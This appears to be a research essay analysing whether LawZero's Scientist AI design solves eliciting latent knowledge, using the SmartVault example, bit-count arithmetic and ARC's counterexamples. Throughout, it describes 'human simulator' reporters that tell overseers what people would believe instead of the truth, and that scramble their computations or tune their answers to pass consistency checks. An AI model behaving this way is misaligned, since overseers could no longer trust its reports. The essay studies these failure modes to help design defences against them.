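Bengio had also said in the talk that "we're not actually solving the ELK challenge". He offered a partial solution in which the system might not reveal all its knowledge, but people could trust it when it was confident. He repeated to 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that the design doesn't completely solve ELK, because its guarantees cover only statements in natural language. In his summary of the interview, Wiblin describes the design more simply as Bengio's way of addressing the problem.

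The July paper describes ELK as "only partially mitigated" and leaves the full problem out of scope. It claims to mitigate the problem for reasoning that the system can put into words, because the Explainer's statements feed into the answer and *J* is supposed to penalise a rationale that doesn't support its conclusion. According to the paper, the problem remains unsolved for knowledge that no natural-language statement expresses.

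This worry differs from the one Bengio raised after his talk. If "the diamond is in the vault" has come to mean "a person would think the diamond is in the vault", the system has a sentence for the question but answers it wrongly. The paper's main text addresses that possibility through Remark 4.7 and Assumption 4.11, and does not include it in its concessions about ELK. An appendix grants, for the sake of argument, that some "residual semantic drift" might occur, but argues that drift would be dangerous only if many errors all allowed the same harm.

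## Does the best explanation of what people say have to contain the truth?

Bengio and colleagues expect good explanations of human statements to include the facts that the statements are about, since one fact can explain why many people agree. But people can also agree because they have all seen the same misleading evidence. An invented example, not taken from their paper, illustrates this second case.

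### Ten people watching one screen

Suppose the SmartVault runs for many nights. On 90% of them, the diamond is there and the footage shows it. On 8%, the diamond is gone and the footage shows an empty pedestal. On the other 2%, the diamond is gone, but a picture in front of the lens makes everything look normal. Each night, ten people watch the footage and write down whether the diamond is there. All ten write what the footage shows, so the records contain ten reports of "present" on 92% of nights and ten of "absent" on 8%.

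A model's score is the number of bits it needs per night to encode the reports. An outcome the model gave probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so an outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Better predictions take fewer bits, and ordinary language-model training lowers the same quantity.

In the *truth model*, the only latent variable is whether the diamond is really there, and the speakers report independently of each other given its value. The diamond is there with probability 0.9, and then everyone writes "present". When it is gone, the footage gives this away eight times in ten, so each speaker writes "absent" with probability 0.8. Then

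- *P*(ten "present") = 0.9 × 1¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.900
- *P*(ten "absent") = 0.9 × 0¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0107
- cost = 0.92 × 0.152 + 0.08 × 6.541 ≈ 0.66 bits per night

In the *appearance model*, the only latent variable is what the footage shows, and everyone reports it correctly. Then

- *P*(ten "present") = 0.92
- *P*(ten "absent") = 0.08
- cost = 0.92 × 0.120 + 0.08 × 3.644 ≈ 0.40 bits per night

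No model can beat 0.40 on average. The truth model does worse because, on nights without the diamond, it gives 89% of its probability to split votes, such as eight against two, and the votes never split. With a gap of 0.26 bits a night, an appearance model that started 20 bits behind in the prior would catch up after 77 nights.

If training adjusts the model's probabilities instead of holding the latent variable to the truth, the variable comes to represent whether the diamond appears to be there, though it may still be labelled "true". Expectation–maximisation, a standard method for fitting latent variables, works out the variable's probable value on each night and then refits the model's probabilities to match. On a night with ten "present" reports, the truth model gives one chance in 88 million that the diamond is gone, because it treats ten people watching one screen as ten independent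 witnesses. The real figure is 2 in 92. The method therefore counts every such night as one with the diamond in place. After a single round, the variable has the value "there" on 92% of nights, and the speakers never err according to the refitted model.

This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that if several observations are independent given a latent variable, that variable must determine anything each observation reveals by itself. Each of the ten reports reveals what the footage showed, so any variable that makes the reports independent must determine what the footage showed. The truth about the diamond doesn't, because the footage may or may not show the diamond when it is gone.

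*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) builds on a result by Joseph Kruskal to show when observations determine a model with hidden classes. Roughly, if three observed variables are independent within each class, and the classes differ enough in what they produce, then the observations determine the whole model except for which class gets which label. Any three of the reports meet these conditions, but the classes they determine are "looks present" and "looks absent" rather than the truth.

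### Adding the truth, and then some instruments

An obvious fix is to include both variables. The truth then influences the footage, which influences the reports, as Bengio and colleagues expect. The probability of ten "present" reports becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, and encoding the reports again takes 0.40 bits on average.

That only equals the appearance model, though, and we can't tell from the reports how often the diamond is really there. If it were there on half of all nights, and the footage looked normal on 84% of the rest, the reports would have the same probabilities, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.84 is also 0.92. The truth variable makes this model longer without improving its predictions of the reports, so a prior that favours short programs would count against it.

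So far the records contain only opinions. A scale under the pedestal would register whether the diamond is there, whatever the footage shows. The reports and the scale together can show three patterns, with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the shortest possible description of them averages 0.54 bits per night. The model with both variables achieves this, but unfortunately so does the appearance model, by treating the scale as an instrument that disagrees with the footage on 2 nights in 92 for no stated reason.

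This changes if we add a second instrument, such as a laser beam that the diamond interrupts. Suppose the scale and the beam disagree with the footage on exactly the same nights. The model with both variables still needs 0.54 bits a night, but the appearance model has to encode each disagreement twice and needs 0.68. The truth variable now saves 0.14 bits a night, and over enough nights that will outweigh any fixed penalty for its length.

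This supports an important part of LawZero's argument. When several instruments register a fact independently of what people think, the best explanation includes the fact. Wentworth and Lorell would call the truth a *natural latent* over the scale and the beam, because each instrument reveals it and nothing else connects their readings. They prove that any other model that makes the same predictions and accounts for the link between the readings must contain enough information to recover the truth. Chemistry has many cases like this, but a dead politician's motives are not one of them, and the records of those motives may be much more like ten people watching one screen.

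### Which variable gets the sentence

A model that contains the truth still has to attach the right sentence to it. In the Scientist AI paper, a causal model is a program that takes the name of a statement as input and returns the rule for that statement's value, so the program also determines what each statement means. One program might attach "the diamond is in the vault" to the truth and "the diamond looks as if it is in the vault" to the footage, while another does the reverse. The two programs are almost equally long, so a preference for short programs barely favors one over the other.

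Measurements can. If somebody reads the scale and the data then says, in factual syntax, that the diamond is not in the vault on a night when the footage looks normal, the swapped dictionary is wrong. But suppose people read the instruments on a random tenth of nights. Out of 1,000 nights, the typical numbers are:

| | Someone measured | Nobody measured |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond there, looks there | 90 | 810 |
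| Diamond gone, looks gone | 8 | 72 |
| Diamond gone, looks there | 2 | 18 |

On the intended reading, "the diamond is in the vault" is false on all 20 nights in the bottom row. On a deviant reading, the sentence means whatever the instruments showed if a human measured, and whatever the footage showed if nobody did. That makes it false on the 2 measured nights and true on the other 18. The data don't record whether the sentence is true on those 18 nights, so both readings fit the data equally well. The program behind the deviant reading can even contain a variable for the truth, which it needs to predict what the scale will show, but it doesn't use that variable to interpret the sentence. More measuring would reduce the number of unmeasured nights, but people only need to ask an AI about nights they haven't measured.

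Bengio and colleagues partly answer this when they remark that they want to restrict causal models so that nothing depends on a later event. If people choose at random on Tuesday whether to check what happened on Monday, the value of a sentence about Monday can't depend on their choice, which rules out the reading in the table. But the sentence could still mean that a check would have found the diamond if anyone had made one. That reading matches the truth wherever human instruments work and differs from it only when a thief leaves something that would pass the check.

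Christiano and colleagues found the same problem when they tried to improve the SmartVault's labels. In one of their strategies, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then supplies the labels herself. If the camera software has a hundred flaws, she might exploit flaw 9 while the watchers think only of flaws 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the watchers then gives wrong answers in training, but one that reasons like a person patient enough to check all hundred flaws gets a perfect score. That reporter would still miss tampering that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

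### When data cannot decide

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it give the same probabilities to everything that anyone will observe. Bayes' rule shows what this does to the two readings of the sentence. For any dataset *D*,

*P*(intended | *D*) / *P*(deviant | *D*) = [*P*(intended) / *P*(deviant)] × [*P*(*D* | intended) / *P*(*D* | deviant)]

When both readings fit the records equally well, the last factor is 1, so even a trillion records leave the odds between them unchanged.

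The usual assurance that enough data will overcome a bad prior depends on one candidate model being closer than the others to the process that produced the data. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), an overview of Bayesian statistics, states that with a finite list of candidates, the posterior settles on the closest one, provided there is no tie. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) describes ties in models of people's choices, where the data narrow the candidates down to a set and the posterior concentrates on the whole set. Any preference for one member over another has to come from something other than the data.

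The intended meaning can come from the prior. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that in some situations a suitable prior identifies a parameter that the data alone leave open. Non-identifiability therefore doesn't rule out LawZero's proposal, but if the Predictor ends up with the intended meaning on unmeasured nights, the data alone won't have determined it.

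Bengio and colleagues mention a harmless case in which their framework can never distinguish two causal models. One model might treat an object's mass in kilograms as determining its mass in pounds, while the other treats it the other way around. This hardly matters, because both give the same answer to any question about what the object weighs. But the two readings of the vault sentence give different answers on the nights the owner cares about.

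*Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes a 1984 complaint by the statistician Brian Everitt about factor analysis, which finds hidden factors behind correlated test scores. Researchers name the factors and then write as though they were real. Everitt argued that if "verbal ability" is whatever certain tests have in common, the phrase is shorthand for the correlations between them. He allowed that a scientist may assume that such a factor corresponds to something in her theory, but on his account the analysis doesn't supply that assumption.

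### What the posterior can settle

Requirement 3.34, that the training objective have the posterior *Pₙ* as its only minimum, does not exclude a human simulator, because *Pₙ* is uniquely defined for any prior, including one that favours the wrong meanings. If the prior strongly favours the intended reading, *Pₙ* answers questions about the vault as well as the evidence allows. If it strongly favours the reading on which a sentence is true when a human check would confirm it, *Pₙ* is a human simulator, and a perfectly trained Predictor would copy it with zero loss.

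The requirement therefore guarantees the right answers only if someone has already built a prior that gives statements their intended meaning. The paper gives them that meaning by defining, for each statement, a variable that equals one when what the statement asserts is true. This definition tells a human reader what the variable is for, but the suggested prior still has to give some weight to every program, including those with a deviant dictionary. Requirement 3.11 adds that at least one correct program exists, but that program may well be tied with a wrong one.

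The paper's requirement for informative data, Requirement 3.16, doesn't decide between the readings either. It concerns only what observable variables could reveal, and a statement counts as observable if somebody might have recorded it, even if nobody did. If a check could have exposed the theft, this includes the diamond's absence on the 18 unmeasured nights. Meeting the requirement would then take data that distinguishes the readings, which the records in the table don't do. Otherwise, the diamond's absence isn't observable and the requirement doesn't apply to it.

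Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem assumes that the meaning of each question is settled. The problem here arises one step earlier, because in the vault example nothing has yet determined which variable the sentence refers to.

### Truth comes cheap under some interpretation

This worry has a more general version in logic. In model theory, the study of how sentences relate to the things they describe, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each property. According to Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some") has an interpretation that makes all of them true.

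Suppose that the records neither prove nor refute "the diamond was in the vault on night 37". By Gödel's completeness theorem, all the records are true under some interpretation that makes the sentence true, and also under another that makes it false. Contextualization produces a dataset of true statements, but many interpretations make those statements true, so an AI can fit the dataset without using the interpretation that people intend.

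The contradiction and entailment tests that Bengio and colleagues propose would catch a Predictor that contradicts itself, but they wouldn't catch one that misinterprets the records consistently, because whatever follows logically from the records is true under all of these interpretations.

Some misreadings do no damage. Suppose an interpretation takes "the diamond" to mean a ruby on the next pedestal and "the ruby" to mean the diamond. It also swaps every property, so "colourless" applies to the ruby and "red" to the diamond. Every sentence keeps its truth value, whether or not it appears in the records, so the owner still gets correct answers. The dangerous interpretations match the intended one on the records but give different answers about night 37.

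A Bayesian could reply that rival interpretations are rival hypotheses, so the system should spread probability over them and be unsure about night 37, not confidently wrong. That is a fair reply to the logical point, which concerns what is possible rather than what is probable. But it assumes that the prior gives the intended interpretation a decent share of the probability.

### What might favour the intended meaning

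LawZero's main reply would be the variety of the data, which semantic anchoring relies on. Arbitrary misreadings do seem unlikely to fit such varied data. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, far too few to exclude every strange meaning, so they must mostly work out the candidate meanings before hearing the word. They also cite evidence that different neural networks converge on similar internal concepts, many of them recognisable to humans. If that holds for the Predictor, it may already have a concept like "diamond in the vault" before it learns the sentence for it. But "what a competent check would show" is a natural concept too. It applies to medicine and physics as easily as to vaults, and it agrees with the truth wherever people can verify an answer, so more data that people can verify won't distinguish it from the truth.

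Interventions allow a test that passive records don't. Requirement 3.28 says that the Predictor must learn to answer questions about what would happen if the system published a given forecast. A tester could therefore ask how likely the diamond is to be in the vault tomorrow, then ask again supposing the system announces tonight that it will be gone. The announcement should change what the guards believe much more than it changes where the diamond is. If the probability moves with the guards' beliefs, the sentence about the diamond has come to mean something about belief. This test is attractive because the tester doesn't need to know where the diamond is.

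The test would detect a Predictor that tracks what people actually think, but probably not one that tracks what a careful person would conclude from the instruments, because the announcement doesn't affect the instruments. Developers could also tamper with the camera and record each time whether the diamond was really there. Those records would be evidence against the appearance reading. But the developers know the answer in every case, so the records fit "what a competent check would show" as well as they fit the truth.

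That leaves the prior's preference for simplicity, and one precedent is discouraging. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could split a person's behaviour into her goals and the way she pursues them. Even if the observer knows all of her behaviour, any goals will fit it, given a suitable way of pursuing them. They also argue, partly informally, that the right split isn't the simplest. Among the simplest are that she wants exactly what she does and gets it perfectly, and that she wants nothing and behaves that way regardless. Reversing both her goals and her way of pursuing them also gives a split about as simple as the right one.

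The Predictor has to split speech into facts and the way people report them. "The world is just as people say, and they report it perfectly" is a short theory. So is "people say these things whatever the facts are". The result doesn't transfer directly, because facts leave traces on scales and in tissue samples, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has only behaviour to go on. It is most worrying for subjects where nearly every record is a communication act. Their remedy is to add assumptions that observation can't provide, and LawZero's pipeline does add some, since its designers decide which records count as facts. (Mindermann later became a co-author of the February 2025 paper that proposed the Scientist AI.)

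Armstrong and Mindermann also note that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the right split is the single character "0" and every other split is enormously long. For any two languages, there is a limit to how much the length of the shortest program for the same task can differ, but that limit can be arbitrarily large. Bengio and colleagues don't say which language their prior would use, and the choice could determine whether "the diamond is in the vault" is a shorter idea than "a person would find the diamond in the vault".

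## Is predicting a human's answer the cheaper solution?

When two reporters score equally well in training, training may produce whichever needs fewer parameters or less computation. Developers can strengthen this tendency by adding a penalty to the loss, such as one for the reporter's complexity. Christiano and colleagues examined five such penalties and found none that would always favor the direct reporter over the human simulator.

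They treat the work as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a case where it would fail. One coherent case is enough to reject the method, even if the case is unlikely. Their results therefore show that the simulator can be the easier solution, but not how often it would be.

### Counting the bits

The obvious first step is to penalize complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of how a person thinks, including all the person's concepts and the connections between them. A direct reporter only needs a rule for finding each concept in the predictor's calculation, which seems shorter. A developer could widen the gap by training a reporter to answer a single question, such as where the diamond is, because the simulator would still need most of the human model.

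Write *H* for the number of bits it takes to specify the human model and how to reason with it, *E* for the bits it takes to extract the observations from the predictor, and *T* for the bits in the translation. The simulator is the simpler reporter when

*H* + *E* < *T*

However, *H* depends only on the human, while *T* grows with the predictor and has no obvious upper limit. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the room as solid bodies, the translation is short. If it uses molecules, atoms or fields, each further layer increases *T* without changing *H*. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't very realistic, but they find a long translation plausible because today's neural networks look so complicated inside.

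They make the comparison more exact with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between alive and dead according to three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The humans see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think about objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. The direct reporter has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each kind of object, and the human simulator has to store how the objects behave. As the patterns get larger, the amount the direct reporter has to store grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the amount the human simulator has to store grows more slowly.

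As an invented example, suppose there are six kinds of object, each a square pattern, and the human's rules for them take 500 bits. If the squares are nine cells wide, storing the patterns takes 6 × 81 = 486 bits, so the direct reporter is slightly simpler. If they are ten cells wide, storing the patterns takes 600 bits, so the simulator is simpler.

### Penalties on time, timing and consistency

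A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The human simulator has to work through the human's model for every question, while the direct reporter can mostly look up what the predictor has already computed. But in a net with 10¹³ nodes, looking something up may be slow if many of the nodes bear on it. Simulating the human's reasoning takes the same time however large the predictor is, provided the training scenes are easy enough to reason about exactly. Harder scenes help only if they slow down the simulator more than the direct reporter. An encrypted message, for example, wouldn't help because neither could decode it. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample much less discouraging than the others, and left open whether a clever dataset could give the direct reporter a lasting advantage.

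Another penalty applies when the reporter uses results that the predictor computes late. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and puts up a fake screen that may rip an hour later. The direct reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor computes whether the screen rips, because that determines what people will believe.

Sometimes, though, what people will believe is determined before what will actually happen. A robber might rig the camera perfectly and only later decide whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, nobody will ever think the diamond is gone, whatever he decides. A reporter can therefore save time by answering "it's safe" once it has determined that *either* the diamond will be safe *or* people will think it is. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, training may produce a reporter that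 uses it.

Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct reporter works with only one. It might locate the diamond by checking whether node 38 equals node 187, and would produce gibberish if attached to a different predictor. The human simulator reads only the video, so it works with almost any predictor. One reason for the penalty is that a reporter that makes sense with only one predictor carries a lot of information about that predictor, so the pair may take fewer bits to describe together than separately.

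A simulator can avoid this penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers otherwise. It has to store a description of the predictor, but that description can be short even when the predictor is enormous, since the same few laws can govern any number of atoms. A predictor that models people can't be quite so simple, because it has to include their psychology. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this added complexity makes the penalty work, since the simulator describes the human part of the predictor just as fully as the direct reporter does.

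A penalty on inconsistency comes closest to LawZero's design, whose objective *J* is supposed to penalise probabilities that don't fit together. Suppose an innocent-looking action X, such as repeatedly reading one location in memory, corrupts the vault's camera 49% of the time, and the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber. The predictor has learned all this. People can see that X happened but don't know that it matters, and they give 1% to tampering and 1% to a successful defence.

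After X, the footage looks normal about half the time. The direct reporter attributes nearly all of these cases to tampering. The human simulator treats tampering and a safe diamond as equally good explanations, so its answers average about 25% for each, and it almost never reports both together. Tampering and the diamond's safety are actually independent, so at those rates they would coincide about 6% of the time. Someone who compared answers across many scenes could notice the discrepancy.

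In this example, LawZero's records could force the Predictor to revise the human's figures of 1% and 1%. Those figures imply normal-looking footage after X about 2% of the time, but the records would show 50%. Both 49% and 1% and 25% and 25% add up to 50%, so *J* would have to check the correlation as well as the total.

Even then, a simulator could learn to adjust its answers until they pass the consistency checks. It would have to learn which way people are wrong about X, and running the whole predictor many times would be slow. But a rough model twice the size of the human's might be enough, and it would take almost no computation compared with a predictor a trillion times the size of the human's. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight", and there may be a consistency check that takes much less computation to pass by answering honestly.

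### What the prize contest added

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to propose better solutions. It received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, and paid out $274,000 in total. The prize-winning proposals got past the counterexamples ARC had already listed, but ARC then described new ones.

Only the direct reporter can tell apart two worlds that look identical on camera, so several entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a simulator that uses this state as a random seed. Suppose a person who saw the footage would give 90% to "safe" and 10% to "stolen". The simulator takes two digits from the predictor's state, answers "stolen" if they fall between 90 and 99, and answers "safe" otherwise. Its answers now differ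 between worlds with identical footage, for reasons unrelated to the diamond. Likewise, a Scientist AI wouldn't be more trustworthy just because its factual answers varied a lot from case to case.

Other entrants proposed penalising reporters whose internal calculations would help someone predict human behaviour. A simulator could avoid the penalty by scrambling its calculations, and if simulation is much simpler than translation, even scrambled simulation may be simpler than translation. The penalty also wouldn't help with the Scientist AI, because the Predictor has to model human behaviour however it answers factual queries.

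A more popular idea was to reward useful answers, such as those that let a second AI work out the predictor's internal state. But a reporter can encode information in its choice of words. Even if developers strip that out, it can still encode information in answers that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. In a related proposal, the predictor describes the situation to a model of human reasoning and uses the model's output. An honest description would save the predictor some computation, but so would a description of a made-up world containing a computer that runs whatever calculation the predictor needs. LawZero also relies on usefulness, since its training favours latent statements that help to predict the records, but a statement can be useful without being true.

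One prize-winning proposal required a reporter's answers to change only slightly when the predictor's state changes slightly. In a series of robberies where a fake screen goes up faster each time, the simulator's answer flips abruptly once the camera misses the screen going up, while the direct reporter's doesn't. This test fails if the predictor represents the world in sentences, because adding the word "not" is a tiny change to a sentence but has a large effect on its meaning. The Scientist AI names its variables with sentences, so it would be an especially poor fit for this test.

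In another winning proposal, developers would train a series of predictors, each a little more capable than the last, and keep every change to the reporter small. While the predictor is simple, the direct reporter may well be the simplest. Later, adapting it to each new predictor should require a smaller change than replacing it with a human simulator. The Scientist AI's Predictor would likewise answer factual queries from the beginning of its training, so the sentences could acquire their meanings while the network is still simple.

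The argument is weakest when the predictor learns a new way of predicting, like switching from tracking objects to tracking cells in the Game of Life. The old translation doesn't cover the new method, and extending it may take more bits than adding a human simulator for that part. The AI would then probably answer directly about some things and imitate people about others, depending on how it stores the knowledge.

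This also matters for the cheap prototype Bengio has mentioned, a fine-tuned version of an existing language model. Such a model already models human speakers in detail before it is trained on factual syntax, so the simulator starts with a large advantage. Even if the prototype imitated people, a Predictor trained from scratch might still do better.

Some entrants suggested training many reporters and trusting the ones that agree, but if most of the reporters are simulators, the simulators will agree with each other. For practical use, Christiano and colleagues had instead recommended training many different reporters and treating a plan as dangerous if even one reports tampering that a person wouldn't have noticed.

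### When the human model is already paid for

Most of these comparisons make the simulator build its own model of people. A system trained on communication acts has one anyway, because it spends much of its training predicting what people said. Christiano had considered this situation in an earlier post, *A problem and three ideas*. In his example, the model of the world takes a trillion bits and includes the people in it. Reading off what a person would answer takes another 1,000 bits, and translating the model's own view into language takes 10,000. The human model *H* has dropped out of the inequality, and what remains is the cost *p* of pointing to it. The simulator is simpler when

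*p* < *T*

With Christiano's numbers, it is simpler by 9,000 bits, so a prior that halves with each extra bit would favour it by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰⁰.

The pointer could be even shorter in the Scientist AI, because its Predictor accepts queries in one syntax for whether a statement is true and in another for whether someone would say it. To simulate a human, the Predictor would only have to answer "the diamond is in the vault" with the probability it gives to "someone who saw this footage would say that the diamond is in the vault". Contextualization is meant to keep the two apart, but it also makes it easier for the network to find what a human would say.

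LawZero's design makes it simpler for the AI to report what it believes. In the SmartVault, training has to discover which of the predictor's unnamed variables make up a diamond, but the Explainer's latent variables are already sentences. If the Predictor forecasts a record by estimating whether "the diamond is gone" is true, a user who asks about that sentence gets the same estimate that the forecast used, and no translation is needed.

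Unfortunately, that doesn't reduce *T* to zero. The Predictor is a neural network that computes the probability of "the diamond is gone" from whatever internal features it has, so the translation from features to sentences now happens inside the Predictor. Using human sentences shortens that translation only if the network also comes to reason in something close to human concepts, which the sentences may well encourage.

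What the design changes more clearly is whether the translation earns anything. The SmartVault's reporter does nothing for the predictor, so *T* is pure cost. In the Scientist AI, a latent statement with the right probability can improve the forecast of a record and so lower the loss. Let *S* be the number of bits that this saves over the whole dataset, compared with giving the same statement the probability a human would. The simulator is then cheaper only when

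*p* < *T* − *S*

In the vault with a scale and a laser beam, including the truth about the diamond saved 0.14 bits a night. At that rate, a direct reporter would need about 64,000 nights to save the extra 9,000 bits it requires. That is far too long for one vault, but the same translation of "in the vault" also applies to every other vault and safe in the data, so *S* could be large for common concepts.

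However, any model that contains the truth gets this saving, and it counts in favor of the translation only if the forecast has to go through the sentence in question. The Predictor can also forecast a record in one pass without any latent statements, and the Explainer can propose other sentences that carry the same information, such as "the scale would read zero". If either route predicts the records equally well, *S* is zero for "the diamond is gone", and the pointer wins. Bengio and colleagues argue that because latent statements send gradients back into the Predictor, the stated reasoning "must actually contribute to predictive accuracy". But gradients reinforce a statement's contribution only if it improves accuracy, and they don't stop the network from reaching the same accuracy by another route.

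I would therefore expect direct answers about the boiling point of water.

Reporting what the AI believes is simpler for a subject like temperature. Countless records depend on temperature, people's concepts fit it well, and an AI can hardly forecast a thermometer reading without representing it. Predicting a human's answer is simpler when the AI reasons in unfamiliar concepts, or when nearly all the data on a subject is what people said about it, because predicted opinion then forecasts the records about as well as the truth would. Both conditions hold for tampering too subtle for any human to detect.

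In his post, Christiano also proposed a way to offset the extra bits that an honest translation needs. A world model that contains English speakers already includes a knowledge of English, which an honest translation has to specify again. He suggested first specifying half the world model and both ways of answering, then considering only completions in which the two ways agree on a set of reliably answered questions. Most completions contain people who talk nonsense, and ruling those out saves about 10,000 bits. If the whole world model takes *N* bits (a trillion), the first step takes *N*/2 + 11,000 bits and the second takes *N*/2 − 10,000. The total is *N* + 1,000, the same as for the simulator alone.

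That is only a tie, and it assumes that a random completion is no better at producing competent speakers than a random translation. To favour the honest answers, Christiano also needed a second, more careful labelling process to catch the mistakes of a simple one. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the proposal with him, identified many problems with it in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* and found fixes for some.

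The Scientist AI avoids one pressure towards imitation. One concern raised in the discussion of *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* was that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and a system that has to match the human's wording needs to understand how the human thinks. The Predictor outputs a probability, so it has no wording to match.

### An average speaker and a careful expert

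A system that has read the writing of millions of people could simulate any of them, and the choice matters a good deal. If it simulates an average speaker, it gives each claim the probability that a typical person would. Those probabilities fit the data poorly when it includes verified facts that many people get wrong. For example, many people believe that lightning never strikes the same place twice, but it hits the Empire State Building many times a year.

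Suppose 60% of speakers endorse some false claim, and the data contains its negation in factual syntax. A simulator of the average speaker assigns the negation a probability of 40% and so needs 1.3 bits to encode it, while a direct reporter needs almost none. With Christiano's numbers, about 6,800 such records would cancel the simulator's 9,000-bit advantage.

Long before that, though, training could switch to simulating a better-informed person. Suppose it takes another 100 bits to specify a careful expert who knows all the verified records. She gets these facts right, so simulating her makes the total description shorter after 76 records. More records of this kind then give the direct reporter no advantage, because the expert agrees with it on every one, and the simulator is still 8,900 bits shorter than the direct reporter. So a system that rejects popular myths isn't imitating the average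 speaker, but it may well be imitating the expert.

Improving the labels doesn't stop a reporter from learning to predict a human's answer. Christiano and colleagues considered using AI assistants to teach people more about the world, so that they could label harder scenes. A reporter could then imitate the best-informed person the assistants could produce. That person's understanding might still fall short of the predictor's, because training a network to predict something can take much less compute than explaining it. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does, which might take far more compute to train.

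The human in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* is already an expert of this sort, because she draws perfect Bayesian conclusions from what she observes. Christiano hoped better training techniques could teach a system to imitate her instead of the error-prone people who supply the labels, but a hacked camera would still fool her.

Simulating the expert's careful reading of all the evidence might take more computation than the Predictor has in a single pass, whereas the Predictor's own estimate may already be available. A reporter could instead start from that estimate and remove whatever the expert couldn't have known. But it would then contain the direct reporter plus a filter, so it should take more computation than the direct reporter alone. Simulating the expert is therefore a serious alternative only where her conclusions can be worked out with less computation,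 such as by using the rule of thumb that the instruments are right.

Christiano and colleagues hoped to exploit something similar. They thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that better penalties could force a typical bad reporter to do direct translation internally and combine it with other tricks. Developers might then be able to extract the translation and use it alone.

Some contest entrants hoped to extrapolate beyond the expert. They proposed training a system on the judgements of a series of evaluators, *H*(1), *H*(2) and so on, each more careful than the last, in the hope that it would generalise to the truth. ARC replied that the system might instead generalise to an evaluator slightly better than any in training, who would still miss some tampering. Developers could label each judgement with its evaluator's number and then ask for a judgement with a very high number.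 But the system may have learned only how judgements with each number were produced, and nobody has ever produced one with that number, so its answer could be almost anything.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a version of this idea to language models. It trains a model under oversight of varying quality and aims to draw out the model's knowledge of an "ideal" evaluator when people use it. ARC's objection still applies, because the model may have a good idea of what a more careful human would say, and no training example shows it an evaluator who can't be fooled.

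### Looking for the reason behind the answers

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room at 10 minutes to still be there at 11 minutes, and both the direct reporter and the human simulator will usually answer accordingly. The direct reporter's answers are consistent because the predictor connects the two facts, perhaps through a strong link between two neurons, while the human simulator searches for a story that a person would find consistent. If developers could trace the reason for the consistency, they could prefer reporters whose consistency comes from the predictor. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they couldn't yet say what a "reason" was.

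ARC pursued this question after the contest. In November 2022 Christiano described a method called mechanistic anomaly detection, which doesn't use a reporter. Developers would look for an explanation of why the footage shows a diamond in cases they trust, which would normally involve the diamond being there. They would then flag any new case in which the footage looks just as good but the explanation doesn't account for it. Much of ARC's later theoretical work has gone into defining such explanations, which it calls heuristic arguments. If the method worked, it wouldn't matter whether simulating a human is easier than translating, because developers wouldn't need to train a reporter that might learn either one. The method would warn the vault's owner about suspicious footage without telling her what had happened, but that may be enough for her to decide whether to trust the footage.

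## Would such a system at worst stay silent rather than state falsehoods?

If the vault's owner gets a warning in time, she can manage without a full account of what happened. Bengio's partial solution to ELK relies on a similar idea. According to the summary of his November 2025 talk, the system "may withhold knowledge, but it won't lie", so people could trust its confident answers.

For a guardrail that checks another AI's plans, a system that at worst stays silent would be nearly as good as a full solution. The guardrail could reject every plan it isn't confident about. The owner would lose some useful plans, but silence wouldn't let a harmful one through, as a confident falsehood would.

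### A classifier with three answers

Bengio starts with statements that are definitely true or false, such as theorems and the outputs of programs. Two thresholds turn the Predictor's probability for such a statement into one of three answers. With thresholds of 0.95 and 0.05, for example, the answer is "true" above 0.95, "false" below 0.05, and "unknown" in between. The July paper calls this a confidence classifier.

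Contextualization supplies the classifier's training examples, since every record is a true statement and its negation is a false one. The verified examples all come from measurements and deductions people can make with existing methods and computers. Whether the system would state falsehoods depends on which other statements the classifier learns to label true.

In his slides *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, Bengio (2025) expects that, with enough data, the classifier will accept only true statements. He expects it to accept every fact that human science can establish, and perhaps others.

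Suppose the verified records include the outputs of many programs, each of which finished within an hour. The system might learn to be confident only about programs that people could run, and withhold answers about the rest. Or it might discover shortcuts and correctly predict the output of a program that would take a thousand years to run, even though nobody could check the answer. It doesn't call a wrong output right in either case. In his talk, Bengio describes the first case, in which the system tells people only what humans would say can be deduced, as the worst that can happen.

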